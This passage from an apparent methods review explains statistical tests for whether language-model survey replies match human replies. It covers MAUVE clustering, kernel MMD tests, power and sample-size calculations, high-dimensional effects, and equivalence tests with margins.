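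Suppose 60 percent of both human and model replies support a project, but the classifier misreads 15 percent of the opposing human replies as support because those replies are sarcastic. The model is never sarcastic, so its replies are classified correctly. People then appear to be 66 percent in favour and the model 60 percent. With 2,000 replies from each, the p-value is typically about 0.0001, although the views match exactly. Errors that are equally common in both samples instead make real differences look smaller. If the classifier mislabels 10 percent of supporting replies and 10 percent of opposing replies in each sample, a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. To catch both problems, researchers can have people code a random subset of each sample, then compare the classifier's error rates on human and model replies.

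Coarser categories tend to produce fewer errors. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) had language models match restated opinions to a list of originals. The models identified the right side of the debate 8 to 24 percentage points more often than the exact opinion. The small Qwen3-8B, for example, identified the right side 92.4 percent of the time and the exact opinion 83.6 percent. A typical error was confusing "trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" with "trophy hunting benefits local communities".

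A stance scale, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour, avoids such confusions by ignoring the reasons for each stance. It suits a claim about how many people hold each position. But it cannot distinguish groups that hold the same stances for different reasons, such as a population that opposes a project because of traffic and a model that opposes it and always cites property values.

Researchers sometimes use sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, as an easy substitute for stance. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, labelled tweets for both and found that sentiment helps to predict stance but is not sufficient. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) reports that, in its data, 60 percent of the tweets on atheism were positive in sentiment, while 63 percent opposed atheism. A tweet that cheerfully praises God, for example, counts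 as both. A test on sentiment would therefore fail a model that had the right stances but a more negative tone, and could pass a model that had the wrong stances.

### MAUVE and its clusters

Clustering offers a way to get categories without a codebook. The best-known method is MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed to score how close machine-written text is to human text. It has five steps:

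1. Collect human and model texts (5,000 of each in their experiments) and embed them all with a language model, by default GPT-2 Large.
2. Pool the vectors and sort them into 500 clusters of nearby points.
3. Compute the share of human texts in each cluster, p, and the share of model texts, q.
4. Mix the two histograms into r = λp + (1 − λ)q, and compute the Kullback-Leibler divergences KL(p‖r) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/rⱼ) and KL(q‖r). Mixing keeps both finite even if a cluster contains text from only one source.
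5. Plot exp(−5 KL(q‖r)) against exp(−5 KL(p‖r)) for every λ between 0 and 1, and take the area under the curve.

KL(q‖r) is large when the model often generates text that people rarely write, and KL(p‖r) is large when the model rarely generates text that people often write. The score is at most 1, which it reaches only if the two histograms are identical.

Suppose responses fall into two clusters, with people split 50 to 50 and the model 80 to 20. At λ = ½ the curve passes through (0.76, 0.79), and the area under it is about 0.88. The total variation is 0.30, a larger difference than that area might suggest. Pillutla and colleagues intended MAUVE for ranking text generators, and it did this well. Across eight combinations of GPT-2 model and sampling method, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.952 with human judgements of how human-like the text was.

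MAUVE gives no p-value, but the area under its divergence curve can serve as the statistic in a permutation test. The clustering step doesn't use the labels "human" and "model", so shuffling them afterwards is valid. However, 500 clusters is far too many for survey-sized samples. With 500 equally large clusters, two samples of 200 people from the same population would have an average total variation distance of about 0.72.

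The histogram also omits part of the difference between the texts. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, write the divergence between two distributions of text as

KL(texts) = KL(clusters) + average KL within clusters.

MAUVE drops the last term, which is never negative, so the cluster divergence is never larger than the full one. Even so, all five divergences tested in the experiments agreed better with human judgements of quality when computed on clusters than when computed on estimated probabilities of whole texts. Two standard divergences also did slightly better than the area under MAUVE's curve. So most of MAUVE's success came from how it represents text, not from the curve.

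To find out what the clusters represent, Pimentel and colleagues checked whether a text's cluster predicts its sentiment, author or topic. Clusters learned from general web text predicted the sentiment of reviews but predicted author and topic poorly. Author and topic became predictable only when the researchers learned the clusters from texts that differed mainly in author or topic.

They also compared 2,500 human-written web articles with another 2,500 that they had altered in known ways. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" hardly changed the divergence, and by this measure these articles were closer to human text than GPT-2 XL's output was. Cutting the articles to a third of their length had a larger effect. Shuffling the words, or removing all the common function words, made the articles look completely different from the unaltered ones.

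These experiments used English text and GPT-2 embeddings, so a newer embedder could give different clusters. Still, they suggest that clusters from an off-the-shelf model may sort survey replies by tone or length, in which case equal histograms would be weak evidence of equal opinions.

### Tests based on paraphrase and predictability

Some newer tests for text have null hypotheses further from P = Q than their names suggest. Park, Choi and Jeon (2025), in *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?*, try to hold content fixed by paraphrasing. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 32,084 hotel reviews (O) and then paraphrase its own paraphrases (G) to produce a third set (S). They argue that if the model's text resembles human text, paraphrasing O into G should change the text about as much as paraphrasing G into S.

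To compare the steps, they embed all three sets and separately sort O and S into two to five clusters. They then assign each review in G to the clusters of its counterparts in O and S. For each review in G, they measure the distance to the average of the G reviews in its O cluster, and the distance to the average of those in its S cluster. The null hypothesis is that these two distances are equal on average. Because each review has a counterpart in every set, they compute the p-value by randomly flipping the sign of each review's difference between the two distances.

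They rejected this hypothesis in most settings for the reviews and for three other collections of text. Many of the exceptions involved single sentences from news articles or a question-answering data set. But the hypothesis is only about which texts group together, so a paraphrase could change the style of every review and still pass the test if the groups stayed the same. People wrote none of the paraphrases, so the study can't show whether human paraphrases would have preserved the groups better than GPT-3.5's did.

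Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity*, compare how predictable two sets of documents are. They train a small neural language model on part of both sets combined. For each remaining document, they compute the average negative log-probability per word, an estimate of its entropy. They then compare the two group means much as a t-test would. They repeat the random split ten times and combine the p-values, which recovers some of the power lost by splitting.

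The test distinguished news topics well. With 100 articles from each of two topics, a version that kept false rejections to about 3 percent or less had a power of 0.80 to 0.99, depending on the topics. An MMD test had a power of 0.25 to 0.71, and a classifier test 0.10 to 0.23. The MMD test used word counts and the classifier test used Word2Vec vectors, both older representations of text, so the comparison doesn't show how the new test would do against tests that use modern sentence embeddings.

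Human and model replies can be equally predictable on average even when they express different opinions. Suppose 70 percent of people write "I support the plan" and 30 percent write "I oppose the plan", while the model does the reverse. In the combined training data, "support" and "oppose" are equally common, so every reply is equally predictable to a well-trained language model. Mean predictability is then the same for people and the model, and the test has no power however many replies are collected. The test would, however, detect a model that wrote "I support the plan" every time.

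### Choosing a representation for a claim

The choice of representation should start from the claim being tested. A researcher can write down which differences between the model's responses and the human ones would refute the claim, then look for a representation that captures only those.

| Claim | Main representation | Difference it should detect | Difference it should ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
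| The model takes each side as often as people do | Stance scale | More opponents in one sample | Longer replies in one sample |
| The model gives the same reasons as people | Topic codes | More mentions of traffic in one sample | More formal wording in one sample |
| The model writes as people do | Style embedding | More casual writers in one sample | A different subject in one sample |

Researchers can use human replies to check whether a representation behaves this way before looking at the model's. Many surveys ask people to choose an option and then explain it, so the researcher knows each writer's position. To check sensitivity, the researcher draws one sample with 60 percent supporters and another, from different people, with 40 percent, then runs the test on their written explanations. Repeating this with new draws shows how often the test rejects. The researcher then draws pairs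 of samples with the same share of supporters, but with long explanations in one and short ones in the other. A test of stance should reject only about 5 percent of these pairs. If it rejects more often for length than for opinion, the representation is unsuitable, even if it scores well on general benchmarks.

Researchers can't check features that a classifier learns from the two samples this way in advance, because the features don't exist until training. But they can train the same type of classifier on the human samples with known differences and see which differences it detects.

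The main representation should be fixed at this stage. Someone who tries six embedders on the model's replies and reports only the one that passes has shown very little. Different representations can rank models in opposite orders, so it is good practice to report several, provided the main one was chosen first. Sai Teja and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in several ways and scored its English replies with a version of MAUVE and with a measure of how far the replies' linguistic features fall outside the human range. Ordinary fine-tuning had a better MAUVE score than one of their methods (0.947 against 0.846), but its linguistic gap was more than ten times as large (5.012 against 0.465). Their method trains the model to stay within those same human ranges, which partly explains its advantage on the second measure.

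Passing a separate test on each representation is also weaker evidence of a match than passing one test on all of them together. Suppose half of the residents are supporters who write casually and half are opponents who write formally. The model's responses are also split evenly, but its supporters write formally and its opponents casually. Stance and style each match exactly, yet no combination of the two occurs in both samples. If the claim covers both, the researcher has to treat each pair of stance and style as a single category and test whether the distributions of these pairs match.

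## How many responses a test needs

The representation decides which differences a test can find, and the number of responses decides how large a difference must be before the test usually finds it. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the share of people who say yes and q the share of the model's answers that do. A test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power with about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

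answers on each side. Telling 50 percent from 60 takes about 385 answers a side, telling 50 from 55 takes about 1,560, and telling 50 from 52 takes about 9,800. The location of the gap matters too. Ten points between 2 and 12 percent take only about 100 answers, because rare answers vary less from sample to sample.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a similar planning calculation, in which distinguishing 50 percent from 57 percent required 796 observations per condition. That figure assumes independent observations, and the paper treats it as a rough benchmark because the study used repeated measures. If answers cluster by respondent or persona, the required number must be multiplied by the design effect.

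### Few people and unlimited model answers

Human answers cost money and model answers cost almost nothing, so it is tempting to make up for a small survey with a huge model sample. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a formula in which power keeps rising towards 1 as the model sample grows. But the formula is for a test on one sample with a known variance. A comparison with people has a second source of error. With n human answers and m model answers, the difference between the two shares has a variance of about

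s² × (1/n + 1/m),

where s² is the variance of a single answer. More model answers shrink 1/m towards zero and leave 1/n alone, so an infinite model sample is worth about as much as doubling both samples. In this table, 50 percent of people say yes and the model says yes 60 or 55 percent of the time.

| Human answers | Model answers | 1/n + 1/m | Power, 50% against 60% | Power, 50% against 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
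| 200 | 200 | 0.0100 | 52% | 17% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.0055 | 78% | 27% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.0051 | 81% | 29% |
| 400 | 400 | 0.0050 | 81% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.0010 | over 99% | 89% |

Increasing the number of model answers from 200 to 2,000 is worth the small cost, but increasing it further to 20,000 adds almost no power. For the five-point gap, the one-sample formula gives a power of nearly 100 percent with 20,000 answers, but the actual power is 29 percent.

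Kernel tests have the same limit. Yan and Zhang (2022) note in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* that when the null hypothesis is true, the estimated squared MMD times nm/(n + m) converges to a fixed distribution. Since nm/(n + m) = 1/(1/n + 1/m), the noise in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n + 1/m. This fits the small gain Gao and colleagues saw in their audit when they enlarged only one of the two samples.

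### A view that 3 percent of people hold

Suppose 3 percent of residents object to a housing project for a reason that the model never gives, and a researcher has 100 answers from each side. Fisher's exact test suits this case. It is a permutation test for a two-by-two table, with the p-value calculated exactly instead of by shuffling. If six people give the reason and the model never does, the probability that random labels would put all six on the human side is

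(100/200) × (99/199) × … × (95/195) = 0.0145.

Doubling this to allow for the opposite extreme gives p = 0.029. Five against zero gives p = 0.059, so the test rejects at the 5 percent level only when the split is at least six against zero. But 100 residents will include three such people on average, and six or more only about 8 percent of the time, so the test misses the difference about 92 percent of the time.

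If the model never gives a particular answer, at least six people must give it for the test to detect a difference, even when both samples are larger but equal in size. For 80 percent power, the human sample must include at least six such people 80 percent of the time, which takes about 263 answers each from the humans and the model.

Extra model answers help much more here than in the table above. With 100 people and 1,000 model answers, the test gives p = 0.008 if two people and no model answers give the reason, and at least two people will give it in 80 percent of samples. With 10,000 model answers, one person is enough, and the power is 95 percent. The variance s² is no longer fixed, because each model answer without the reason lowers the estimated share in the pooled data, which makes even one or two human mentions surprising. The human sample still limits the power, because a view that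 nobody in the sample expressed can't count as missing from the model's answers. With 50 people, nobody gives the reason in 22 percent of samples.

These figures assume that the researcher named the reason in advance. If the researcher instead tests 20 reasons with Holm's method, the smallest p-value must meet a threshold of 0.0025. With equal samples, a reason that never appears in one sample must then appear at least ten times in the other, and 80 percent power requires more than 400 answers in each sample.

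A general test on embeddings would need far more. Let S be the distribution of the missing replies, and suppose the model matches people otherwise, so P = 0.97Q + 0.03S. Then

MMD²(P, Q) = 0.03² × MMD²(S, Q) = 0.0009 × MMD²(S, Q).

The noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so the number of answers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the missing share. If a kernel test needs 20 answers per side to distinguish S from Q directly, it needs about 22,000 per side to detect that 3 percent of answers are missing. For Fisher's test, the number needed grows only with the inverse of the share.

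### Why power falls with dimension

Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Some early simulations suggested that this hardly matters for kernel and distance tests. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, trace that impression to how researchers set up the simulations.

Researchers can measure how a test's power changes with dimension by using two Gaussian distributions with the same spread but different means. If the means are 1 apart in one dimension, the researchers have to decide whether the means also differ in the coordinates they add. Two studies chose differently, and neither justified its choice. Gretton and colleagues shifted every coordinate, by (1, 1, …, 1), and found that power barely changed with dimension. Another study shifted only the first coordinate, by (1, 0, …, 0),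 and found that power fell fast as dimension increased.

Reddi and colleagues propose comparing a test's power across dimensions only on "fair" alternatives, which keep the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions constant as the dimension grows. That divergence largely determines how hard the two are for any test to tell apart. For Gaussians with unit variances that differ by a shift in mean, it is half the squared length of the shift. A shift of (1, 0, …, 0) gives 1/2 whatever the dimension d, but (1, 1, …, 1) gives d/2, so the simulations that shifted every coordinate made the problem easier as they added dimensions.

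The power of the MMD test against fair alternatives fell with dimension at every bandwidth tested, both when the distributions differed in mean and when they differed in the variance of one coordinate. The median heuristic gave the best bandwidth for Gaussians with different means, but larger bandwidths worked better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails.

Another source of confusion was a theorem that the error in estimating the squared MMD doesn't get worse with dimension. The theorem is correct, but the quantity being estimated shrinks. For unit variances, a mean shift of length Δ and a bandwidth of √d,

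MMD² ≈ Δ²/[(d + 2)e],

where e is 2.718. With Δ = 1, the squared MMD is about 0.031 in 10 dimensions and 0.00037 in 1,000. The noise under the null hypothesis shrinks too, but only as 1/√d, so in this example the number of answers needed grows roughly as √d. With a bandwidth that grows more slowly than √d, the squared MMD shrinks exponentially. Reddi and colleagues describe their analysis as a first step that does not completely settle how these tests behave.

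A simpler test shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the two distributions differ by half a standard deviation in one coordinate and not at all in the others, which are independent. With 200 answers a side, a test based on the squared distance between the two average vectors has this power:

| Coordinates | Power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 768 | 16% |
| 3,072 | 9% |

A test that used only the right coordinate would have a power of 99.9 percent in every row. The other coordinates add noise but no evidence, which is a strong reason to choose a representation with few features unrelated to the claim.

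### What Euclidean distance misses in high dimension

A distance test also detects fewer kinds of difference in high dimensions. The squared distance between two responses is a sum over all coordinates. When there are many weakly related coordinates, this sum is nearly always close to its average, so the distances contain little information beyond their average. For example, with 200 independent standard normal coordinates, two random points are about 20 apart, and nearly all pairs are between 18 and 22 apart.

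Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, work out what remains. Let V and W be the total variances of the two distributions, each summed over all coordinates, and let δ be the distance between their means. In high dimension the squared energy distance is approximately

D² ≈ 2√(V + W + δ²) − √(2V) − √(2W).

This is zero whenever the means and the total variances agree, however much the distributions differ in other ways.

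In one simulation, each of 200 coordinates followed a normal distribution in one sample and a Poisson distribution in the other, both with mean 1 and variance 1. With 50 observations in each sample, the usual energy test rejected equality in 5.7 percent of runs, about as often as if the distributions had been identical. An MMD test with a Gaussian kernel did no better.

Their remedy is to split the coordinates into small groups, measure the distance within each group, add up these distances and take the square root. If each coordinate is its own group, the distance between x and x′ becomes

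√(|x₁ − x′₁| + |x₂ − x′₂| + … ).

The energy distance then behaves like a sum of energy distances, one per group, so differences in the shape of each coordinate's distribution add up instead of being lost. In the same simulation, this version rejected equality every time. On earthquake recordings with 512 measurements each, it gave a p-value below 10⁻⁹⁰, compared with 0.070 for the usual energy test.

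The grouped distance misses differences that appear only across groups. In another simulation, 200 coordinates came in pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair in one sample and 0.1 in the other. The test rejected the null hypothesis in every run when it grouped the coordinates by pair, but in only 6.3 percent of runs when it treated each coordinate separately.

The grouped distance suits questionnaires, where each question can be a group. In the earlier example, people answer 2 or 4 and the model mostly answers 3, with equal means and variances. If every item in a long survey followed this pattern, a test using Euclidean distance could easily miss the difference, but one using the grouped distance should detect it. Embeddings have no such natural groups. Rotating all the vectors together changes the grouped distances but not the Euclidean ones, so the result of a grouped test would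 depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

More data also lets the ordinary tests detect more kinds of differences. Yan and Zhang show that if the total sample size grows more slowly than √d, where d is the number of coordinates, kernel and energy tests mainly detect differences in means and total variance. If it grows faster than √d but more slowly than d^1.5, they also detect differences in the covariances between coordinates. With still faster growth, they begin to detect finer differences in shape. For 768 coordinates, √d is about 28 and d^1.5 is about 21,000. These growth rates are not cut-offs, but they suggest that a few hundred replies could reveal differences in means and covariances and little else.

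### Embeddings vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates

All these high-dimensional results assume that the coordinates are at most weakly related. But the coordinates of text embeddings vary together, so the vectors lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. The number of dimensions of the surface is called the intrinsic dimension.

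Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that in this case the power of a kernel test depends on the intrinsic dimension and not on the number of coordinates. They point out that Reddi and colleagues' negative result does not consider this kind of structure. Their theorem allows some noise around the surface if the noise in each coordinate is small compared with the bandwidth divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) has a similar result for tests based on nearest neighbours.

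Measured intrinsic dimensions are low. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of 768-coordinate embeddings of variations that a language model wrote on a medical text. For Llama-3.2-1B, the estimate ranged from 4 to 32 as the temperature varied. A population's replies to an open question probably vary in more ways than rewrites of one text do. The intrinsic dimension can also depend on the instruction that some embedding models accept to name the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that instructions for classification or clustering tended to give a lower intrinsic dimension than instructions for search.

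Even 20 dimensions can be expensive. For smooth distributions, Cheng and Xie's guarantee requires a sample size proportional to

Δ^−(2 + d/4),

where Δ is the squared difference between the two densities, added up over the surface, and d is now the intrinsic dimension. Halving Δ multiplies the required sample by 8 if d is 4, and by 128 if d is 20. This covers the hardest smooth differences, and a plain shift in the average embedding is much easier to find. The guarantee also needs a suitable bandwidth. On images of handwritten digits, Cheng and Xie got better results with bandwidths much smaller than the median distance. *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022) objects that the theory assumes a kernel that treats all directions alike, which may work poorly in practice.

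### Estimating power before the study

These formulas rarely fit a real survey closely enough to plan with. A researcher who has human answers from a pilot or an earlier survey can estimate the power by simulation instead:

1. Split the human respondents at random into two groups of the planned size.
2. In one group, replace a known share of the responses with altered ones.
3. Run the complete test on the two groups, with the planned representation, statistic and number of shuffles.
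4. Repeat this about 1,000 times with new splits and record how often the test rejects.
5. Do the same for other shares and sample sizes, including a share of zero.

With a share of zero, the test should reject about 5 percent of the time, and a much higher rate points to a mistake in the procedure. For the crime question, suppose the altered response is always "somewhat safe", to imitate a model that falls back on the commonest answer. A chi-square test with 200 answers a side would give roughly these results:

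| Share of answers replaced | Total variation | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 11% |
| 25% | 0.12 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.24 | 99% |

Reaching 80 percent power against a 10 percent replacement would take about 2,350 answers a side. This estimate applies only to the alteration tested, so it makes sense to try several, such as removing a minority view, exaggerating the gap between parties, or substituting replies from an older model. If the pilot is too small to split, the researcher can sample from it with replacement. But exact repeats will then be more common than in a real survey, so the estimate will overstate the power of any kernel that relies on identical replies.

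In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested methods for evaluating simulated users by deliberately altering some of those users. Their simulator replayed real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on things like web apps and documents. In one alteration, they told the simulated users to approve broken work. They then drew 200 matched pairs of populations, one altered and one not, and counted how often each method gave the unaltered population the better score. The table shows the results by the number of sessions in each population. For the three earlier evaluation suites, it uses each suite's best-performing metric.

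| Method | 10 sessions | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action distribution (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SimulatorArena | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| SWE-Together | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| VISTA | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The action-distribution score classifies what users do in each turn, such as reporting a bug, and measures how much the simulated and real shares of each action overlap. The overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

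These win rates differ from power because a useless method would have a win rate of 50 percent but a power of only 5 percent. Zhou and colleagues count an alteration as detected only if the score falls in at least about 97.5 percent of the draws. By that rule, 10 or 25 sessions are too few for the action distribution to detect the approval of broken work, but 50 should be enough.

More sessions did not help every method. SWE-Together stayed near chance, and VISTA more consistently favored the users who approved broken work as the populations grew. When the altered users instead stated all requirements at the start of the session, all four methods improved with more sessions.

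Alterations were much harder to detect when they affected a smaller share of sessions. With 100 sessions per population, the action distribution separated altered from unaltered populations with an AUC of 0.96 when every session in the altered population had the requirements stated early, 0.65 when a quarter did, and 0.56 when a tenth did.

Zhou and colleagues altered simulated sessions, which can make a flaw look like an improvement. Their unaltered simulator took more turns than real users did, so cutting its sessions short brought it closer to real behaviour, and its action-distribution score rose by 18 points out of 100. Altering human responses avoids this problem because the two groups start with the same distribution, and any change in the mix of responses moves them apart.

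## Showing a match instead of failing to find a difference

Suppose 50 percent of people say yes to a question and a model says yes 70 percent of the time. With 20 answers from each side, a test at the 5 percent level misses this difference about three times in four. A second model says yes 51 percent of the time. With 100,000 answers from each side, the same test detects the difference more than 99 percent of the time. A researcher who treats every non-significant result as a match would usually accept the model that is 20 points off and reject the one that is 1 point off.

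Liu and Gandy cite both faults as reasons not to use an ordinary test as evidence of a match. Collecting more data fixes the first fault but worsens the second, because no language model matches a population exactly.

### Making the difference the null hypothesis

An equivalence test swaps the two hypotheses. The researcher picks a distance D and an equivalence margin θ, the largest difference that still counts as a match, and tests

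H₀: D(P, Q) ≥ θ against H₁: D(P, Q) < θ.

Rejecting this null hypothesis is evidence that the model lies within θ of the population. The significance level now limits the chance of accepting a model that is too far off, which is the most important error here. A model can no longer pass just because the study was small, since the null hypothesis isn't rejected when there is too little data.

For a single share, the standard method is a pair of one-sided tests. One tries to rule out that the model's share is too high by θ or more, and the other that it is too low by θ or more. Doing both at the 5 percent level amounts to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −θ and θ. Here 52 percent of the sampled people and 55 percent of the model's answers say yes, and the margin is 10 percentage points:

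| People | Model answers | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | −5.3 to 11.3 | Does not reject equality | Match not shown |
| 400 | 4,000 | −1.3 to 7.3 | Does not reject equality | Match within 10 points |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 2.2 to 3.8 | Rejects equality | Match within 10 points |

The ordinary test gives the same result for the first two rows, although only the second has enough data to support a claim of a match. In the last row, both tests correctly reject their null hypotheses, because the model differs from people but by less than 10 points.

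The human sample limits how small the margin can be. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, call this limit the precision floor. It is 1.645 times the standard error of the human estimate, and extra model answers don't lower it. With 200 people whose answers split about evenly, the floor is 5.8 points, so even a perfect model could not pass a 5-point margin. Assuming unlimited model answers, the test needs about 860 people for a perfect model to pass that margin 80 percent of the time, and about 1,720 if the model is really 2 points off.

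### Kernel equivalence tests

Comparing free-text responses requires a distance between whole distributions. Liu and Gandy use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and build two tests of the null hypothesis that MMD(P, Q) ≥ θ.

Their first test relies on a normal approximation. With N answers in total, it declares a match if

√N (estimated MMD² − θ²)/σ̂ < −1.645,

where σ̂ estimates the standard deviation of √N times the estimated MMD². The approximation holds when the two distributions differ and the samples are large. When the distributions are equal, the estimate follows a different law, a weighted sum of chi-squared variables that shrinks faster. With a small margin the data sit close to that second case, and the test declares too many matches.

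This can go badly wrong on a yes-or-no question. With the kernel that scores identical answers 1 and different answers 0, the squared MMD is twice the squared gap between the shares answering yes, and σ̂ is roughly proportional to the observed gap. If the observed gap is zero, σ̂ is close to zero too, and the test declares a match however few answers there are. If a model is exactly 10 points off and the margin is 10 points, the test should wrongly declare a match 5 percent of the time. It does so about 16 percent of the time with 100 answers a side, 9 percent with 1,000 and 6 percent with 10,000. The pair of one-sided tests never makes this mistake with 100 answers a side, because its interval is always too wide to fit inside the margin.

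Liu and Gandy's second test avoids the normal approximation by using the triangle inequality. Write P̂ and Q̂ for the observed samples. Then

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, P̂) + MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(Q̂, Q).

The middle term is the observed distance, and the outer two are sampling errors. If the true distance is at least θ, then θ minus the observed distance can't exceed the sum of the sampling errors. So the researcher declares a match only when θ minus the observed distance exceeds the 95th percentile of that sum.

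The sampling errors are unknown, since nobody has P or Q. The test estimates them with a bootstrap:

1. Redraw the human sample from itself with replacement, and compute the MMD between the redrawn sample and the original.
2. Do the same for the model's sample.
3. Add the two distances.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the sums.

The bootstrap test is cautious because it treats the two sampling errors as if they always pushed in the same direction, when they often cancel. For the yes-or-no question with 400 model answers and 400 human answers, shares near 50 percent and a 10-point margin, the observed gap must be below about 2.1 points to pass the bootstrap test, but only below 4.2 to pass the one-sided tests. A model that matched the population exactly would pass the bootstrap test about 45 percent of the time and the one-sided tests about 76 percent.

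Most of that loss is avoidable when one of the samples comes from a language model. Model answers are cheap, so researchers can collect a very large sample of them, which removes one of the two sampling errors. With the same 400 people, the pass rates then rise to about 96 and 98 percent.

### What the experiments found

Liu and Gandy ran each of their experiments 100 times at the 5 percent level. Several used a relative of the MMD, the kernel Stein discrepancy, which compares a sample with a distribution whose formula is known up to a constant. (Nobody has such a formula for a human population, so only the MMD versions apply to surveys.)

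In the simplest experiment, the two distributions were bell curves with different means. Both kinds of test rarely declared a match when the true distance was well beyond the margin. When the distance was exactly at the margin, only the bootstrap test kept its error rate at the intended level, and the normal test did worst with small margins. When the distance was below the margin, the normal test found matches more often than the bootstrap test.

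The experiment closest to survey text used images of handwritten digits. One distribution contained only 1s, and the other mixed 1s and 3s, much as a model might mix normal answers with a few strange answers. Each image has 784 pixels, about as many numbers as a typical text embedding. The normal test again produced too many false matches, which Liu and Gandy attribute to the high dimension. The bootstrap test stayed within its intended error rate and nearly always found a match when the distributions were identical. On a 50-dimensional probability model with samples of 500, both tests stayed within their intended error rates, and the normal test was more powerful.

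None of this involved text, and both tests' guarantees hold only as the samples grow. The bootstrap version is still the better choice for comparing a few hundred embedded replies, because the main purpose of the test is to avoid falsely claiming a match.

### Robust tests

A robust test also uses a margin, but its null hypothesis is D(P, Q) ≤ θ. It rejects only when the data show that the model differs from the population by more than θ, so a trivial difference no longer leads to rejection just because the sample is huge. The composite null hypothesis that Acharyya and colleagues built from harmless rewordings has this form.

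Robust tests fix only one of the two faults. Their null hypothesis is still that the model is close enough, so a small study will usually fail to reject it. Liu and Gandy make this point about other researchers' robust tests, which use the same discrepancies.

The two kinds of test work well together. With a 10-point margin, a 90 percent interval of −1 to 7 points shows a match, an interval of 12 to 20 shows a mismatch large enough to matter, and an interval of 4 to 16 shows neither. An ordinary test can't identify this third result, which is probably the most common one for surveys of a few hundred people.

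### Where the margin comes from

Everything now depends on θ. Liu and Gandy propose a way to compute it from the data. Let η(95) and η(80) be the 95th and 80th percentiles of the summed sampling errors from the bootstrap. Setting

θ = η(95) + η(80)

gives the bootstrap test at least 80 percent power if the two distributions are identical, apart from errors in the bootstrap itself. To get the same power against models up to some distance θ′ away, the researcher adds θ′. In their MMD experiments the actual power was close to 100 percent, so the rule picks a wider margin than it needs to.

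For a yes-or-no question split about evenly, the rule gives these margins:

| Answers per side | Margin, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27 |
| 400 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 |

Under this rule, a team that surveys 100 people can pass a model that is 20 points off, while a team that surveys 10,000 would have to fail the same model. The rule gives the smallest difference a study could have ruled out, which is worth knowing before paying for a survey. But whether the model matches depends on how large a difference is acceptable, and the rule doesn't determine that.

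*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes showing a match from failing to find a difference. It reports the smallest equivalence margin each comparison would have passed, but calls these figures exclusion bounds and does not claim equivalence. One comparison could rule out only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more, and the paper labels it inconclusive.

Conventional margins can be impractical and arbitrary. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* suggests 0.01 as a typical margin for comparing model and human effects on a scale from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no answers split about evenly, a study would need roughly 43,000 people in each of its two experimental conditions for a perfect model to pass 80 percent of the time. Hardly any study could use that margin, and the convention doesn't explain why a difference of 0.02 would be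 too large.

Shao and colleagues choose the margin in advance, based on the intended use, and set it in the units of the quantity being compared. Suppose a city will consult residents further on any housing project with less than 60 percent support, and past projects have mostly scored below 50 or above 70. An error of 10 points would rarely change a decision, so 10 points is a defensible margin. If most projects scored between 55 and 65, an error of that size could change most decisions, so the margin would be too wide to be useful.

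An MMD has no natural units, but a researcher can choose θ based on a specific change in the replies. The distance grows in proportion to the share of replies replaced, so θ can be the distance produced by, say, replacing 5 percent of the human replies with a stock refusal. This interpretation holds only for that kind of change, and a different flaw with the same MMD could be much worse.

A model can also fall within a margin on overall distance while omitting a minority view. If 4 percent of people hold a view that the model never expresses, and that 4 percent is spread over the model's other answers, the total variation distance is only 0.04, which is within a margin of 0.05. A claim that covers minority views needs separate margins for those views.

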